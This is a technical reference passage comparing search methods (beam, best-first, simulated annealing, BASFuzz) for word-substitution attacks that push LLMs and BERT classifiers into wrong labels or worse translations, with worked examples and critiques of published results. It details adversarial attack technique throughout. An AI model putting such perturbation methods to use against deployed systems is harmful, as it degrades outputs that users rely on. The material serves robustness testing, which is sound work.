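Two earlier search methods from the BASFuzz group test chat models as classifiers by changing words in the instruction as well as in the text to be classified. *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, adaptive beam search (ABS). The prompt asks the model to state its confidence in every label to three decimal places, and the search tries to lower the stated confidence in the correct label. ABS ranks words the way BASFuzz does, except that it measures the fall in confidence instead of BLEU, and it takes replacements from WordNet.

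After the first round, ABS recalculates its width every time:

$$b = b_{min} + \frac{b_{max} - b_{min}}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(s_i, s_i')$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts in the beam, and $I$ is 1 if text $s_i$ has a lower confidence than its counterpart $s_i'$ in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. For example, with limits of 2 and 6, the width is 5 if three of four texts improved and 2 if none did.

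The beam therefore widens when the search is going well. Xiao and colleagues reason that many improvements indicate a promising area, while few improvements suggest that the program should concentrate its effort. The opposite rule would also be defensible, since a search that has stopped improving may be stuck and need more alternatives.

ABS can also backtrack. It stores the best text found so far and substitutes it for the worst text in the new beam if the stored text scores better. ABS updates the stored text before making this comparison, so when a round finds a new best text, that text would occupy two places in the beam unless the program removes duplicates.

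This is a weaker form of memory than BeamAttack's. In the earlier film-review example, ABS would store the text with words one and two changed, which has the lower confidence, and never return to the text that leads to a successful attack, which has only word one changed. Backtracking helps when a round raises the model's confidence, but not when a round lowers it and produces a text from which the search can't succeed.

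Across three datasets and five models, ABS had an average success rate of 86.1%, ranging from 61.9% to 99.0%. PWWS, the strongest of five rivals, averaged 68.2%, calculated from its three dataset averages. ABS also used 219 fewer queries on average. PWWS ranks words differently and uses greedy search, so the adaptive width alone does not explain the gap.

*ABFS* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the beam with best-first search. It keeps a queue of texts sorted by confidence and always expands the text with the lowest confidence, whichever round produced it. For each text it expands, it ranks the words again by deleting them one at a time, and adjusts the scores using each word's recent history. It then tries synonyms for the words in their new order. The search ends when it succeeds, empties the queue or reaches a query limit.

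In the film-review example, ABFS first tries changing each of the three words in the original and queues the text with word one changed. It then tries changing each of the other two words in that text and finds the one that flips the label. A new text can enter the queue only if it scores better than every text found so far, so ABFS can return to texts that were once the best, but not to one that scored slightly below the best when it was found.

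Ranking the words again takes many queries. With 12 changeable words and 10 replacements each, fully expanding one text can take 132 queries. Two such expansions use more queries than an entire beam search of width 2.

ABFS had an average success rate of 64.3% on news articles. Across all 15 combinations of model and dataset, it changed only 1.0% of the words, counting the instruction as part of the text. Xiao and colleagues contrast the 64.3% with 13.5% for StressTest, but that is a weak baseline, since TextFooler reached 38.4% on the same news dataset against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Xiao and colleagues' opening example is also doubtful, because changing "boosting" to "dampening" in a sentence about investor optimism makes the model classify the news as negative, which seems to be the right answer.

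### A benchmark that changes only the search

None of these comparisons isolates the search algorithm, because the methods also differ in their replacements, rankings or constraints. Yoo and colleagues built a benchmark in which every algorithm searches the same allowed texts. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, short film reviews and sentence pairs, and attacked an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the two sets of reviews. They tested each of the five pairings of model and dataset with three sources of replacements, for 15 scenarios in total: counter-fitted word vectors, HowNet and WordNet. Each scenario used 1,000 texts, or 500 for the film reviews. No algorithm could change a stop word or change the same word twice.

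Their beam search doesn't follow a ranking. It tries every remaining word in every text in the beam, in every round, so the cost grows with the square of the number of words:

$$Q = 1 + WT + bT\,\frac{W(W-1)}{2}$$

For 12 words with 10 replacements each, beam search needs 781 queries at width 1 and 5,401 at width 8, while a ranked greedy search needs 133. These counts are derived from the pseudocode and assume that nothing stops the search early.

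The table shows results for BERT with replacements from HowNet. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only. The genetic and particle swarm algorithms work with 60 texts for up to 20 rounds.

| Search | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random order | 72.3%, 279 queries | 48.8%, 49 | 82.6%, 30 |
| Greedy, ranked by masking | 92.3%, 344 | 53.6%, 58 | 85.1%, 47 |
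| Greedy, every word | 93.2%, 3,668 | 78.6%, 214 | 87.3%, 77 |
| Beam, width 4 | 95.0%, 10,766 | 80.6%, 392 | 89.2%, 97 |
| Beam, width 8 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 81.2%, 632 | 89.4%, 125 |
| Genetic | 89.3%, 11,015 | 80.0%, 1,670 | 89.0%, 477 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6%, 62,346 | 82.4%, 2,039 | 89.1%, 398 |

Widening the beam from 1 to 8 raised the success rate in all 15 scenarios, but usually not by much. Calculated from the published results, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.4 percentage points and averaged 2.1, while the number of queries grew by a factor of 1.6 to 6.8. The largest gain was on short film reviews with WordNet, where success against BERT rose from 59.4% to 65.8%.

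The choice of word sometimes mattered far more than the beam width. On short film reviews with HowNet, trying every word instead of following the ranking added 25 points and used 156 more queries. Widening the beam to 8 then added 2.6 points and used another 418. On Yelp reviews, trying every word added less than one point and used more than ten times as many queries. BeamAttack and ABS both follow a ranking, so on short texts they might gain more from reconsidering the order in which they try words than from widening the beam.

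Particle swarm search outperformed the beam of width 8 by an average of 1.2 points but needed 6.3 times as many queries, even with one extreme case left out. The genetic algorithm used more queries than this beam in 11 scenarios and had a higher success rate in only one.

Beam search also made the smallest changes. On the Yelp reviews that every algorithm successfully attacked using HowNet, beam search with width 8 changed 2.4% of the words, compared with 4.7% for ranked greedy search and 6.1% for particle swarm. Most of this advantage again comes from trying every word, since unranked greedy search changed only 2.5%.

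Yoo and colleagues then recorded the success rate at different query budgets. On both kinds of review, ranked greedy search succeeded much more often than beam search at small budgets, but beam search overtook it as the budget grew. At the smallest budgets, a random order worked better than ranking by masking, because ranking uses up queries. On sentence pairs, which are short, ranking often didn't help enough to justify the queries it used. They recommend beam search for a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for longer texts, unless the number of queries doesn't matter.

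### The case for simple heuristics

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, argue that benchmarks like this one say little about search, because almost any method will do. They attacked BERT under Yoo and colleagues' word-vector constraints and again with the constraints removed, and added some very simple methods. One of these goes through the words in random order, tries a single random replacement for each and keeps it if the score improves. Another repeats this until the label flips or it reaches a limit. These are the results on short film reviews:

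| Method | With constraints | Without constraints | Words changed without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one pass | 11.5%, 5 queries | 68.3%, 12 queries | 50.6% |
| Random, repeated | 17.3%, 15 | 98.7%, 16 | 37.5% |
| Greedy, ranked by masking | 17.8%, 30 | 99.6%, 154 | 16.6% |
| Greedy, every word | 20.6%, 35 | 100%, 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8%, 175 | 100%, 2,504 | 8.9% |

With the constraints in place, repeated random sampling succeeded 79% as often as the beam and used 9% as many queries. Berger and colleagues found that this is because words have few close neighbours in the vector space. The constraints require a similarity of at least 0.9, and the average word in the vocabulary has only 0.72 neighbours that close. Words with at least one such neighbour have 2.63 on average, and the other constraints remove some of those. This leaves a search algorithm so few options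 that a random choice is often as good as a careful one.

This is a strong objection to the word-vector results, but it doesn't carry over directly to the rest of the benchmark. HowNet and WordNet offer more replacements, and beam search gained more over greedy search with them. The repeated random method also has an advantage, because it can change the same word several times.

The results without constraints support the heuristics only if the size of the change doesn't matter. Random sampling succeeded on nearly every review in 16 queries, but it replaced more than a third of the words, with no check that the meaning stayed the same. The beam used over 150 times as many queries and changed 8.9% of the words. The success rate doesn't reflect this reduction in changed words, which matters to a tester who needs small changes.

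Later work on larger models also gives some support to guided search. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) found that search algorithms did significantly better than random search on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, though the algorithms were choosing which kinds of text change to test, not individual words.

### What a fair comparison requires

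Searches cover the same allowed texts only if they use the same replacements, similarity thresholds, and rule on changing a word twice. There must also be enough allowed texts for the choice between them to matter, which researchers can check by counting the replacements that pass the constraints. Reporting the share of words changed alongside the success rate shows whether a method that uses little computation is succeeding by making larger changes.

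The methods also need the same query budget, including queries for ranking and for failed attempts. Matching their nominal beam width is not enough, as the growing beam of Zhao and colleagues shows. Recent work on testing chat models applies the same principle. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) fixes the total computing time for a beam search over prompt tokens and tunes only how to divide that time between rounds and beams. *Value Probes* (2026) describes a beam search over conversations. The search makes many calls per turn and an ordinary test makes only one, so both get the same total number of tokens.

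*Value Probes* also includes a beam that chooses at random which candidates to keep. Comparing this beam with the ordinary test measures the effect of branching, and comparing it with a scored beam measures the effect of the score. The word-substitution studies usually don't separate the two effects.

Comparing attacks at a single query budget can still mislead, so a report should plot success rate against the number of queries. With 100 queries per text, LimeAttack broke BERT on 37.4% of questions from Yahoo, while the best of its four rivals reached 36.3%. With a budget of at least 1,000 queries, LimeAttack reached 66.0%, but one rival reached 67.2%.

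## Accepting worse candidates: simulated annealing

Simulated annealing keeps only one text, so it avoids the extra queries of a wide beam, and the simplest version makes one query per step. The search sometimes accepts a worse text so that it can recover from an early mistake.

Simulated annealing is named after the slow cooling of a solid, which lets its atoms settle into an arrangement with very low energy. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, credit the method to two 1980s papers, one by Kirkpatrick and colleagues and one by Cerny. In a search for adversarial text, the objective score takes the place of energy, so lower scores are better.

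### The acceptance rule

Each step makes a random change to the current text, queries the target model and compares the two scores. Let $\Delta$ be the new score minus the old one. The program then applies the Metropolis rule, which physicists introduced in 1953:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\Delta/T}\right)$$

Simulated annealing always accepts a change that lowers the score. It accepts a change that raises the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. It then lowers $T$ according to a cooling schedule and repeats the step.

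In the earlier film-review example, restoring word two raised the confidence from 0.65 to 0.80, so $\Delta$ was 0.15. The program would accept this move 86% of the time at a temperature of 1, 22% at 0.1 and about 0.00003% at 0.01. At very high temperatures, the search accepts every move and becomes a random walk. At a temperature of zero, it never accepts a worse candidate, which makes it a greedy method called hill climbing.

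If the temperature stays constant and the program is as likely to propose a change as its reverse, the exponential makes the search spend time on each text in proportion to $e^{-J/T}$ in the long run, where $J$ is the text's score. At a temperature of 0.1, the search spends 7.4 times as long on a text scoring 0.40 as on one scoring 0.60, and at 0.01 it spends about 485 million times as long.

A cold search therefore strongly favours the best texts, but it can take extremely long to reach them because it gets stuck in local minima, which are texts that no single change improves. Annealing starts hot so that the search can move around, then cools.

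### Cooling schedules

Three schedules are common. The constants in this table are only for illustration.

| Schedule | Formula | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $0.1 - 0.001t$, but at least 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric | $0.1 \times 0.97^t$ | 0.074 | 0.005 | almost 0 |
| Logarithmic | $0.1/\ln(1+t)$ | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.014 |

Logarithmic cooling slows down so much that the temperature falls by only a third between steps 100 and 1,000. It is also the schedule with the best-known guarantee. Hajek proved in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) that, with $T(t) = c/\log(1+t)$, the probability that the search is at a best possible text approaches 1 if and only if

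$$c \ge d^*$$

Here $d^*$ is the depth of the deepest local minimum that isn't itself a best text. A local minimum's depth is the smallest rise in score that the search must accept to get from it to a best text. For example, if a local minimum scores 0.60 and the search must accept a score as high as 0.75 to reach a best text, the depth is 0.15.

This guarantee does not help a search of a few hundred queries. If a local minimum has a depth of 0.15 and $c$ equals 0.15, the probability of accepting a rise of 0.15 at step $t$ is $1/(1+t)$. Over 300 steps these probabilities add up to 5.3, so the search would escape about five times if it proposed the right change at every step. But a text with 12 changeable words and 10 replacements for each has 120 possible changes at each step. If only one of them leads out of the local minimum, the expected number of escapes in 300 steps is 0.04.

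Raising that number to one would take about $10^{52}$ steps. The same sentence has only about $3 \times 10^{12}$ changed versions, so trying all of them would be far quicker. These are calculations from Hajek's schedule, for a single trap. The search is more likely to escape if many changes lead out of the trap. With 30 such changes instead of one, it could escape once in 300 steps on average, but the number of such changes depends on the text, not on the theorem.

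Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis reach the same conclusion for annealing in general. They call such guarantees "largely irrelevant" in practice because their constants are often larger than the number of possible solutions. In theory, even a random walk has a better long-run guarantee of visiting the best solution at least once. They also found no convincing theoretical reason to lower the temperature instead of keeping it constant.

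Hajek's theorem also concerns where the search ends up, while an attack can stop at the first text that flips the label, even if other texts would score lower. The case for annealing in this field therefore has to come from experiments. Its record on classic computer science problems is mixed. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis report that, given the same computing time, annealing was up to about 5% better than older methods at dividing some networks into two parts, but it consistently did worse than the best specialized method for planning a travelling salesman's route.

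### Matching the temperature to the score

A temperature means nothing without the scale of the score, because the acceptance rule depends only on $\Delta/T$. To accept a worsening of $\Delta$ with probability $p$, the temperature has to be

$$T = \frac{\Delta}{\ln(1/p)}$$

Suppose random changes that make things worse typically raise the model's confidence in the right label by 0.05. The search should start at a temperature of about 0.1 to accept such a change 60% of the time, and finish at about 0.01 to accept it only 1% of the time. If the program records confidence in percentage points, both temperatures must be 100 times higher. A tester can estimate the typical increase by querying the model with a few random changes before the search.

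In an earlier paper, *Unsupervised Paraphrasing by Simulated Annealing*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2019) used annealing to reword sentences without training on pairs of paraphrases. At each of 100 steps, their program replaces, inserts or deletes a word. It searches for a sentence with a high score, which is the product of similarity of meaning, difference in wording from the original, and fluency. They tried starting temperatures between 0.005 and 0.09 and settled on 0.03, cooling linearly to zero. They point out that 0.03 looks small but depends on the scale of their score.

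Liu and colleagues also tested the acceptance rule. They measured quality with iBLEU, which rewards overlap with a human paraphrase and penalizes copying the input. The program scored 12.4 with cooling and 10.6 with the temperature fixed at 0.03. Hill climbing and starting temperatures that were too high also did much worse than annealing with cooling. So for paraphrasing, both accepting worse sentences and cooling helped.

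The printed formula doesn't quite fit these results. The fluency factor multiplies the probabilities of all the words, so ten words with a probability of 1/10 each give $10^{-10}$. With scores that small, the search would accept every change at a temperature of 0.03, and moderately raising or lowering the temperature would have no effect. The program probably used a rescaled version of the fluency factor.

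Annealing also needs a graded score. If the search sees only the top label, as in the setting that Guo and colleagues study, $\Delta$ is zero for every text that fails to flip the label, so the search accepts all such texts at any temperature.

### BESA

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *BESA*, applied annealing to adversarial text because a fixed ranking can lead a search astray. They had found cases where changing the three top-ranked words failed but changing only the first and third succeeded, as in the film-review example. Their program works as follows:

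1. Mask each word in turn and let BERT propose replacements. Discard those with a different part of speech or a sentence similarity below 0.5.
2. Query the target model with each remaining replacement, and keep the one that lowers the confidence in the right label the most. Each word now has a single replacement.
3. Rank the words by how far their chosen replacements lower the confidence.
4. Start from the original text at a temperature of 1000. Make 20 proposals, each of which swaps in the replacement for a randomly chosen word, and apply the Metropolis rule to each one. Stop if the label flips.
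5. Lower the temperature, widen the range of words to choose from, and make another 20 proposals. Continue until the temperature falls below 50.

The objective score adds a small penalty for each changed word:

$$y = P_{true} + 0.01 \times (\text{number of changed words})$$

A swap therefore improves the score only if it lowers the confidence by more than one percentage point. In round $t$, counting from zero, the program picks a random position in the ranking between $t$ and $4t$, where position 0 is the top-ranked word. After each round it adds one to $t$, then divides the temperature by $1 + t$. The temperature falls from 1000 to 500 to 167. The next value would be 42, so the search stops after three rounds.

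| Temperature | Ranks it can choose from | Chance of accepting a rise of 0.04 | Chance of accepting a rise of 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | 99.996% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 2 to 5 | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| 167 | 3 to 9 | 99.98% | 99.4% |

These probabilities follow from the printed settings. The largest possible rise is 1.01, because the confidence can rise by at most 1 and a swap adds at most 0.01. Even then, the program accepts the change more than 99% of the time. The starting temperature would have to be about 10,000 times lower for the rule to have any real effect.

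The search is therefore almost a random choice among the top-ranked words. In the first round, it can only change the top word, so 19 of the 20 proposals repeat the same swap. In the second round, it adds words ranked two to five in random order. The printed algorithm never restores a word, and 20 random picks from four words have about a 99% chance of including all four, so the top five words will almost certainly all change by the end of this round unless the label flips first. The last round adds words ranked six to nine.

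This can still work better than a fixed order. In the film-review example, the program would change word one and then pick either word two or word three. If it picked word three, it would find the text that flips the label. If it picked word two, it would fail at any temperature, because changing word two lowers the score. The Metropolis rule always accepts such a change, and the program can't undo it. BESA benefits here from the random order, not from accepting worse texts.

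Yang and colleagues compared BESA with five other attacks. The table shows their results against BERT on short film reviews. BAE, like BERT-Attack, takes its replacements from BERT and follows a fixed ranking.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 73.9% | 20.9% | 1,845 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.2% | 15.3% | 3,381 |
| PWWS | 81.0% | 14.7% | 2,598 |
| BAE | 83.2% | 14.4% | 1,945 |
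| Particle swarm | 92.4% | 11.9% | 53,699 |
| BESA | 97.9% | 11.0% | 6,373 |

BESA succeeded most often and changed the fewest words. It took 3.3 times as long as BAE but about an eighth as long as particle swarm. The extra time raised the success rate much less on natural language inference, where BESA succeeded on 99.3% of one dataset in 3,864 seconds and BAE on 98.9% in 1,022. On long film reviews, BESA took 56,251 seconds to reach 99.8%, while PWWS reached 97.2% in 26,760. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of queries, so a tester who pays per query can't work out the cost.

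### ATGSL

Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Text Generation by Search and Learning*, used temperatures that fit the score. Their annealing attack, ATGSL-SA, collects replacements for each word from WordNet and HowNet. At each of 20 steps, it picks a random position and swaps in the replacement that lowers the confidence the most. It then compares the new text with the current one, using a score that also penalizes loss of meaning:

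$$s = P_{true} + 0.01 \times (\text{number of changed words}) + 0.1 \times (1 - \text{Sem})$$

Sem is the similarity between the new text and the original, measured by a sentence encoder on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop of 0.1 in similarity therefore carries the same penalty as changing one more word.

ATGSL-SA's temperature starts at 0.1 and never falls below 0.01. Suppose the current text has two changed words, a confidence of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.90. Its score is 0.60 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.63. A proposal changes a third word, which raises the confidence to 0.63 and lowers the similarity to 0.80. The score rises to 0.68, which is 0.05 worse. ATGSL-SA accepts the proposal with probability 0.61 at the starting temperature and 0.007 at the lowest. BESA's score ignores similarity, so the same proposal is only 0.04 worse, and BESA accepts it almost every time.

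The cooling formula is unusual because it responds to the meaning of the text:

$$T' = T_{init} - \frac{t}{T}\left(\text{Sem}(X_{adv}) - \text{Sem}(X_{new})\right) - C\,t$$

Here $X_{adv}$ is the current text, $X_{new}$ is the proposed text and $C$ is the cooling rate. If the proposed text is closer to the original than the current text is, the temperature rises, which is meant to keep the search from settling too early.

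The formula doesn't define $T$, and the printed settings don't include a value for $C$. If $T$ is the number of steps (20), a similarity difference of 0.02 at step ten shifts the temperature by 0.01. If $T$ is the starting temperature (0.1), the same difference shifts it by 2, or 20 times the starting value. Anyone reimplementing the attack would have to check the published code, because the second reading would bring back BESA's problem whenever the similarity improves.

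Li and colleagues also tried to replace most of the search with a trained model. They ran ATGSL-SA repeatedly on 5,000 texts from each dataset until they had 40,000 successful adversarial texts. They masked the changed words in these texts and trained BERT to fill them in. The resulting attack, ATGSL-BM, masks several random positions at once, takes the trained model's two best words for each and forms all the combinations. It keeps the ten texts closest to the original in meaning and picks the one most effective against the target. A third attack, ATGSL-FUSION, anneals but sometimes restarts from a text produced by the trained model.

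These are the results against BERT on short film reviews:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATGSL-SA | 94.1% | 72 | 8,785 |
| ATGSL-SA without HowNet | 89.6% | 79 | 7,854 |
| ATGSL-BM before training | 86.3% | 63 | 4,848 |
| ATGSL-BM | 97.4% | 43 | 4,032 |
| ATGSL-FUSION | 98.9% | 87 | 8,327 |

The generator used 40% fewer queries than annealing and took less than half as long, but it changed more of the words (14.5% versus 11.3%), and its texts were less similar to the originals.

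Training the generator also took 19,652 seconds. If the attack times cover the 1,000 test texts, the generator saves about 4.8 seconds per text and makes up for its training time after about 4,100 texts. But the 19,652 seconds can hardly include producing the training data, because annealing takes almost nine seconds per text and that total allows only half a second for each of the 40,000 training texts.

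The queries used for training take much longer to recover. Li and colleagues list an average of 55 queries for the training stage. If that applies to each of the 40,000 texts, producing the training data took 2.2 million queries. The generator saves 29 queries per text, so it would have to attack about 76,000 texts to save as many queries as training used. Both totals are calculated from the published averages. The generator might suit a company that tests the same classifier repeatedly, but not someone who wants to test 1,000 inputs once.

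The generator may also have been trained on some of the film reviews used to evaluate it. Li and colleagues say they took 5,000 texts from each test set for training and another 1,000 unseen texts for evaluation, but they list only about 3,000 film reviews in the test set.

### The missing comparison

Neither paper shows what accepting worse texts contributes. Measuring this would require running the same program three times with the same replacements and query budget: once with its normal temperatures, once accepting only improvements and once accepting everything. Yang and colleagues credit annealing for BESA's lead over BAE and BERT-Attack, but they never switched off the acceptance rule. Unlike those attacks, BESA also tests replacements for every word before ranking the words, then changes them in a partly random order. Each rival also ran with the settings its authors recommended, so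 the attacks didn't search the same set of allowed texts.

Li and colleagues compared BESA with their own attacks, which is almost a comparison of very high temperatures with suitable ones. ATGSL-SA had a higher success rate than BESA in all 20 pairings of dataset and model, by an average of 1.9 percentage points (calculated from their results). Against BERT on short film reviews, the lead was only 0.9 points, and both attacks changed 11.3% of the words. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the acceptance rule and the variable temperature. But ATGSL-SA also takes its replacements from different sources than BESA does, and removing one of them, HowNet, lowered its success rate by 4.5 points. The choice of replacements could therefore explain the whole lead.

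The times can't be compared across the two papers either. Particle swarm took 53,699 seconds to attack BERT on short film reviews in Yang and colleagues' test, but 4,532 seconds in Li and colleagues' test, where it was faster than BESA.

Cleaner comparisons exist for a related task, searching for instructions that make a language model more accurate. In *GrIPS* (2022), Prasad and colleagues edited an instruction over ten rounds, keeping the best of five candidates in each. The model's average accuracy was 57.8% with greedy search and 57.5% with annealing, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

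Their temperature fell exponentially from about 8 to 1.4. If their program scored accuracy in percentage points, it would accept a candidate five points worse with probability 0.54 in the first round and 0.02 in the last. That range is sensible, so a badly scaled temperature probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. On an older model, a beam of width five raised accuracy from 53.7% to 56.5%, but it scored up to five times as many candidates per round.

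*Plum* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2023) compares a hill-climbing program and an annealing program that differ in only one line. With no limit on calls to the model, hill climbing reached 56.3% accuracy with 10,588 calls, and annealing reached 54.9% with 13,900. With calls capped at 8,000, annealing did better, reaching 56.9% to hill climbing's 55.2%. Annealing scored two points higher with the cap than without it, so much of the difference between the methods may be chance.

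These studies don't settle the question for adversarial text, where the search needs to find only one failure rather than an instruction that works well on average. Annealing may also be more useful when the set of possible changes is hard to search. *Search and Learning for Unsupervised Text Generation* (2023) describes a group of text-rewriting programs that mostly use annealing. The researchers used hill climbing for summarization, where they had designed a simpler search space, and for simplification, where they had tailored the edits to the task. A word-substitution attack with ten well-filtered replacements per word may be closer to those simpler cases. Testing this would require switching off only the acceptance rule, as Xiao and colleagues did for the annealing step in BASFuzz.

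## The combined algorithm, step by step

BASFuzz works down a ranked list of words and, like any beam search, keeps several texts at once, but it chooses most of the surviving texts partly at random. Xiao and colleagues combined beam search with annealing because each might correct the other's weakness. Annealing follows a single text, so it can miss a good series of changes. A beam of fixed width tends to settle too early on the texts that looked best in the first rounds.

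The program defines the loss $L$ as the negative BLEU score, so a higher $L$ means a worse translation, and searches for text that raises $L$. For classifiers, it replaces BLEU with the confidence in the original label.

### Before the first round

The program first joins the instruction and the text to be translated into a single input, $I_{ori}$, so the search can also change words in the instruction, such as "German" in "Please translate the following German sentence into English". The beam starts with only $I_{ori}$, which is also the initial best text, $I^*$.

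The program then masks each word that isn't a stop word and ranks the words by

$$WIR(w_i) = \text{softmax}(\delta_i)\cdot\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = L(I_{ori}^{\,i}) - L(I_{ori})$$

where $I_{ori}^{\,i}$ is the input with word $i$ masked. Xiao and colleagues chose the settings for the loop in pilot runs and used them for every dataset and model:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Replacements per word | 10 |
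| Failure threshold | BLEU below 0.2 |
| Starting temperature | 1 |
| Cooling factor $\gamma$ | 0.3 |
| Beam width at the start | 2 |
| Smallest and largest beam width | 2 and 6 |
| Width increment $\sigma$ | 1 |
| Base probability of keeping the best text | 0.9 |

### One round with numbers

Suppose the translation of the original input has a BLEU of 0.45. The program swaps the top-ranked word for each of its replacements in turn, and the target model translates each new text. This example has four replacements instead of ten, and the BLEU scores are invented. The other columns follow from the printed formulas.

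| Candidate | BLEU | Chance of acceptance | Share used for entropy | Sampling weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.30 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

**Acceptance.** The program compares each candidate $I'$ with the original input and accepts it with probability

$$p_{SA}(I') = \min\left(1,\; e^{\Delta L/T}\right), \qquad \Delta L = L(I') - L(I_{ori})$$

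This is the Metropolis rule with the sign reversed, because the search is raising $L$ instead of lowering it. The model translates candidates A and C worse than the original, which raises $L$, so they always pass. It translates B slightly better, so $\Delta L$ is −0.05 and B passes with probability $e^{-0.05} \approx 0.95$ at a temperature of 1. All four candidates pass in 93% of such rounds, and we assume they do here.

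**Best text and temperature.** C has the lowest BLEU, so it becomes $I^*$. The program then lowers the temperature. After $t$ rounds it is

$$T(t) = \frac{T(0)}{1 + \gamma \ln(1+t)}$$

which gives 0.83 after the first round.

**Stopping.** If an accepted candidate has a BLEU below 0.2, the program returns $I^*$ and stops. As long as the original scored at least 0.2, the acceptance rule won't reject a candidate below 0.2, because its BLEU is lower than the original's. No candidate scores below 0.2 in this example, so the search continues.

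**Width.** The program turns the losses of the accepted candidates into shares that add up to one, then calculates their entropy:

$$p_j = \frac{L_j}{\sum_i L_i}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log(p_j + \epsilon)$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is $10^{-10}$ and only prevents the logarithm of zero. The entropy here is 1.37. The new width is

$$b_{t+1} = \max\left(b_{min},\; \min\left(b_{max},\; b_t\left(1 + \frac{H}{b_{max}}\right),\; b_t + \sigma\right)\right)$$

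With a current width of 2, the middle term is 2 × (1 + 1.37/6) ≈ 2.46. This is the smallest of the three terms, so it becomes the new width. The published description doesn't include a method for converting it to a whole number of texts.

**Keeping the best text.** The program puts $I^*$ in the next beam with probability

$$p_e = 0.9 + 0.1\,p^*, \qquad p^* = \frac{e^{L(I^*)}}{\sum_i e^{L_i}}$$

For C, $p^*$ is 0.28, so $p_e$ is 0.93. If the program keeps C, it removes C from the pool of accepted candidates and reduces the number of free places by one.

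**Filling the other places.** The program draws from the remaining texts at random, without replacement, with probability proportional to $e^{L}$. If the width rounds to 2, one place is left, and the probability of filling it is 0.35 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.33 for D. B translates better than the original, yet it is almost as likely to be kept as A.

The next round changes the second-ranked word in every text in the beam. If the search reaches the end of the ranking without success, the program still returns $I^*$, so a tester has to check the returned text's score before counting it as a failure of the model.

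### Why the acceptance rule rejects so little

The program scores each candidate before deciding whether to accept it, so the acceptance rule doesn't change the number of queries in that round. The number in the next round depends on how many texts are in the beam, and there are usually enough accepted candidates to fill it. So the rule can only help by changing which texts stay in the beam.

It has little power to do that, because it compares every candidate with the original input, whereas standard annealing compares a new text with the one it came from. Suppose the second round changes another word in C and the BLEU rises from 0.30 to 0.44. The new text has lost nearly all of C's progress, but the program always accepts it, even at a temperature of zero, because 0.44 is still below the original's 0.45. Once the search has made good progress, most candidates pass automatically.

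Candidates that score above the original also usually pass, because the temperature is high for a score between 0 and 1 and falls very slowly. These values follow from the printed settings:

| Rounds completed | Temperature | Accepts a BLEU 0.05 above the original | Accepts a BLEU 0.20 above the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 95% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 92% | 71% |
| 30 | 0.49 | 90% | 67% |
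| 100 | 0.42 | 89% | 62% |

Each round uses up one word in the ranking, so few sentences have enough words for even 30 rounds. The temperature would take about $10^{13}$ rounds to reach 0.1.

BASFuzz has the drawbacks of slow cooling without the guarantee of Hajek's theorem. The theorem applies to a search that compares each text with its predecessor and can keep making changes indefinitely, and BASFuzz does neither. Its cooling schedule does satisfy the theorem's condition, because the temperature behaves like $3.33/\log(1+t)$ in the long run and no local minimum on the BLEU scale can be deeper than 1.

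BASFuzz also handles rejection differently from ordinary annealing, which keeps the current text when it rejects a change. BASFuzz drops the rejected candidate and returns its parent to the beam only if the parent is the best text so far.

As a result, the combined method fails on the film-review example from the start of this reference, where changing words one and three flips the label, but changing words one, two and three does not. After the first round, the beam contains the text with word one changed. The second round also changes word two, which lowers the confidence from 0.80 to 0.65. The new text becomes $I^*$, and the text with only word one changed is lost. Accepting worse texts doesn't help, because that text isn't among the candidates and the program never restores a word.

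BASFuzz can leave a word unchanged only if none of the word's replacements beats the best text so far, $I^*$. In that case, $I^*$ will probably go into the next beam unchanged.

### A width that only grows

Xiao and colleagues intended the beam to widen when the candidates are diverse and narrow when they become alike, but the printed formula can't narrow it. Entropy is never negative, so the middle term is at least $b_t$, and so is $b_t + 1$. The width can only stay the same or grow until it reaches 6. Xiao and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as a safeguard against narrowing too fast, but in the formula it only limits growth to one place per round.

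Entropy is also a poor measure of diversity here. It is highest when all the shares are equal, so candidates with identical scores produce the largest value. In the worked round, four candidates with the same BLEU would have had an entropy of 1.39, slightly more than the actual 1.37. The formula therefore gives the widest beam when the scores are most alike, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

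In practice, the entropy mostly depends on the number of candidates. While the search is running, every accepted candidate has a BLEU between 0.2 and 1, so no share can be more than five times another. The entropy of $n$ candidates is therefore at most about 0.31 below its maximum of $\ln n$. For 30 candidates, it is between 3.09 and 3.40. At width 3, any entropy above 2 triggers the maximum growth of one place, and from there on the scores have practically no influence on the width.

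By contrast, the beam width in adaptive beam search, the group's earlier method, can fall as well as rise. Xiao and colleagues kept it between 1 and 6 in most experiments and raised the upper limit to as much as 10 for longer texts and more robust models.

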